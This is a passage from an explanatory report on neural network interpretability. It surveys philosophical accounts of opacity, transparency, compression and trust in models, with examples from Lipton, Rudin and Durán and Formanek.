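Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus", according to *Lies and deception*, an article about the firm's later campaign against a Californian AI bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, eventually conceded that it was untrue. Carmack admitted that he hadn't proofread the statement and called it "clearly incorrect". These details come from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares,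 who knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and roughly what changing that number would do. Yudkowsky applauded Transluce for tracing the mistake about 9.11 to neurons for dates and Bible verses, but said that such a bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

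They also argue that what people do know about AI is at the wrong level. Someone who asks how the differential in a car lets two wheels turn at different speeds doesn't want to hear about quantum fields, even though physics fully determines what the gears do. Similarly, weights and activations are too low a level for most questions about a model's behaviour. This is a good reply to the argument from access, and it is compatible with the statistical programme, which aims to find a higher level at which a short answer is possible.

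### Which steps would a person have to know?

Philosophers had already faced a similar problem with computer simulations, which may take more steps than anyone could check. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all.

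*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes the relevant elements to be the steps of an argument that would justify the result. A person might lack access to the steps, or might have access but be unable to check them all. Llama 3.1 405B is a clear example of the second problem. To produce one token, it performs roughly one multiplication for each of its 405 billion weights. Someone who checked one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need almost 13,000 years to check the multiplications for that token.

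But checking a calculation is different from understanding it. After 13,000 years, this person would know that the arithmetic was right but might still have no idea why the model wrote "apple". A programmer, by contrast, can't check every comparison a program makes when it sorts a million names, but knows why the names come out in order. Durán and Formanek partly allow for this by letting someone who already knows how a standard circuit works count it as a single step. With enough such shortcuts, even a long calculation becomes easy to survey. Clustering, factor analysis and circuit tracing can be seen as attempts to find them in a trained network.

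Humphreys later proposed a kind of opacity specific to machine learning, called "representational opacity." *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that this means nobody can tell how a network represents its subject. The parts of an ordinary scientific model, such as a term for friction, often have a definite meaning. With a deep network, scientists leave much of the choice of such parts to the training process. Representational opacity is close to Green's complaint about unit 123.

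Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, thought that people who called models interpretable were often talking about different things. Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency, which apply to the report's smallest and largest examples as follows:

| Kind | What it requires | XOR network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | Yes | No |
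| Decomposability | Every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning | Yes | Disputed |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how the training method behaves, and can prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution | Does not apply, since a person chose the weights | No |

Lipton points out that people have none of the three. They explain their decisions afterwards, as when a doctor mentions similar cases, and this can be informative even if the brain reached the decision another way. The explanations can also mislead. For example, an admissions officer may cite an applicant's "leadership" to disguise racial discrimination.

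Lipton also warned that a number whose meaning seems obvious can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Regression on an activation matrix has the same problem. A hidden unit's weight in a probe depends on which other units the probe can use, so a researcher may learn little about the unit itself from the weight's sign.

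These distinctions are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of models that are supposed to be readable, makes its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. But decomposability depends on what people know as well as on the model. Nanda and colleagues did not change the weights of the network that adds numbers modulo 113, but nobody could say what most of its hidden units were for until they analysed it.

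In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel divides transparency into knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. Researchers with an open-weight model can know a good deal about the code and the run, but not the algorithm, because training produced a method that nobody wrote down. Creel argues that partial transparency is still valuable when full transparency is impossible. A record of one run might reveal a hardware fault even to someone who doesn't know the algorithm. However, a trained network may not have an algorithm in the usual sense. If language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, as some researchers believe, there may be no single method to know.

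### Is there a short description to find?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people can understand only what they can describe compactly, and doubt that networks for complicated tasks have a compact description. They start with noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long written instruction books for it. Any short list leaves out much that would improve a player's game.

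Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go. When they wrote, researchers had been unable to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, much below 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed versions either. Compression is difficult because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and the ones in a famous song are red. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a description without them is missing some of what the network has learned.

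Lillicrap and Kording doubt that neural networks can be summarised the way physicists summarise a gas, by its temperature and pressure. They argue that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They recommend explaining networks by their architecture, training objective and learning rule instead. For a network that learns to recognise objects, these three fit into fewer than 100 lines of code, and engineers can use them to build other networks.

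That recipe omits the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether a description of how vision works would then have to include all of ImageNet. It also suggests that trained networks may have shorter descriptions than anyone has found so far, because only certain sets of weights perform well and these may share essential properties. A recipe is also little help in finding a particular fault. Pomerleau knew how he had trained his network, but that did not tell him about the grass.

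Another weakness in the argument is that it concerns a network's whole ability. One behaviour may have a short description even if the rest does not, as Arora and colleagues' work on verb agreement suggests. Lillicrap and Kording propose a demanding test for a description of the whole, that someone could use it to program an equally capable network without training. The account of addition modulo 113 nearly passes, since anyone can program a sum of five cosines and get the right answers, but no account of a language model is close to passing.

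Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), links this to compression. Good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, and networks that learn to generalise also develop internal structures that compress information about the world. The network that stopped memorising sums and began using waves fits this account well. But a compressed description can still be unreadable, as the networks with 100,000 numbers show.

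Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for an explanation in this field. It should concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes through a mechanism, and make claims that evidence could refute. Rosenberg's tree of phonemes would fail the third condition, since it groups sounds without showing how NETtalk produces them. An attribution graph backed by interventions has a better chance of meeting all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers need continuing help from philosophers to clarify such assumptions. Only work on real networks can show whether the conjecture is justified.

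### Trust without transparency

Doboszewski and Elder separate two worries about opaque models. People may be unable to tell whether a model's results are reliable, and they may learn little from it about what it models.

Durán and Formanek address the first worry as it applies to simulations. They accept that nobody can check every step, but argue that scientists are still justified in believing the results if the process is reliable, meaning that its results are usually true. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine raises the chance that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

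Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness, where models built in different ways give the same result. For example, researchers compared two epidemic simulations, one that followed individual Italians and one that followed whole populations linked by travel. The third is a record of past successes and failures, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

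Some of this evidence is harder to get for neural networks. A programmer can check a simulation against its equations, but no equations specify what a language model should say. Networks can also agree because they share a mistake, as with the false starfish. A good record supports trust only in similar situations, and it is hard to tell which situations are similar without knowing what the network relies on, as Pomerleau found at the bridge.

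Durán and Formanek also admit to a regress, and they cannot say where it ends. A simulation is only as trustworthy as its parts, such as the program that generates its random numbers, and the methods for testing those parts need to be reliable too.

Some settings require decisions to be explainable as well as reliable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which can rule out opaque models no matter how accurate they are.

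Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, addresses the second worry. She argues that the main limit on scientists' understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, and that complexity matters much less. For example, Lipton describes a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Knowing every weight would not have revealed the cause, and using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have endangered patients with asthma.

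Explaining the pattern took medical knowledge, which is consistent with Sullivan's argument. But somebody first had to notice how the model was using asthma, which is much easier in a model that people can read. Sullivan's account also applies best when scientists use a network to study something else. When they want to know why a language model refused a request, they are studying the network itself, and evidence about the outside world will not help them much.

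### Choosing a model that people can read

Rudin thinks people should use interpretable models in the first place for high-stakes decisions. She calls the widely assumed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least where each column of the data already has a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models made more difference, because the team could spot problems in the data, correct them and train again.

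People can also combine a readable model with what they know themselves. COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to predict arrests, does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges have to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

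1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

A model with three rules about age and past crimes leaves far less room for such errors.

Rudin doubts that a black box can be explained well afterwards. A common method for image networks highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the answer. In one example, the highlighted parts were almost the same for the answers "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so the highlighting showed where the relevant information was but not what the network did with it.

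Lipton had already raised two problems with preferring simple models in general. First, familiar kinds of model are not always readable. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, and a linear model may match a network's accuracy only if engineers first process its inputs until they mean little to anyone. Second, insisting on transparency could rule out every system able to match people at complicated tasks. Doctors might trust a simple model more, but patients could be worse off if it made more mistakes.

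Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of data. She allows that some applications might need a black box, though she had not come across a high-stakes decision that did. Language models are much harder to replace, since nobody has written a readable set of rules that can translate, program and answer questions as well as they do. Engineers can restrict a network so that its parts are easier to identify, as Korznikov and colleagues did by letting only a few hidden units be active at once. But someone still has to find out what each unit means and how the layers combine them.
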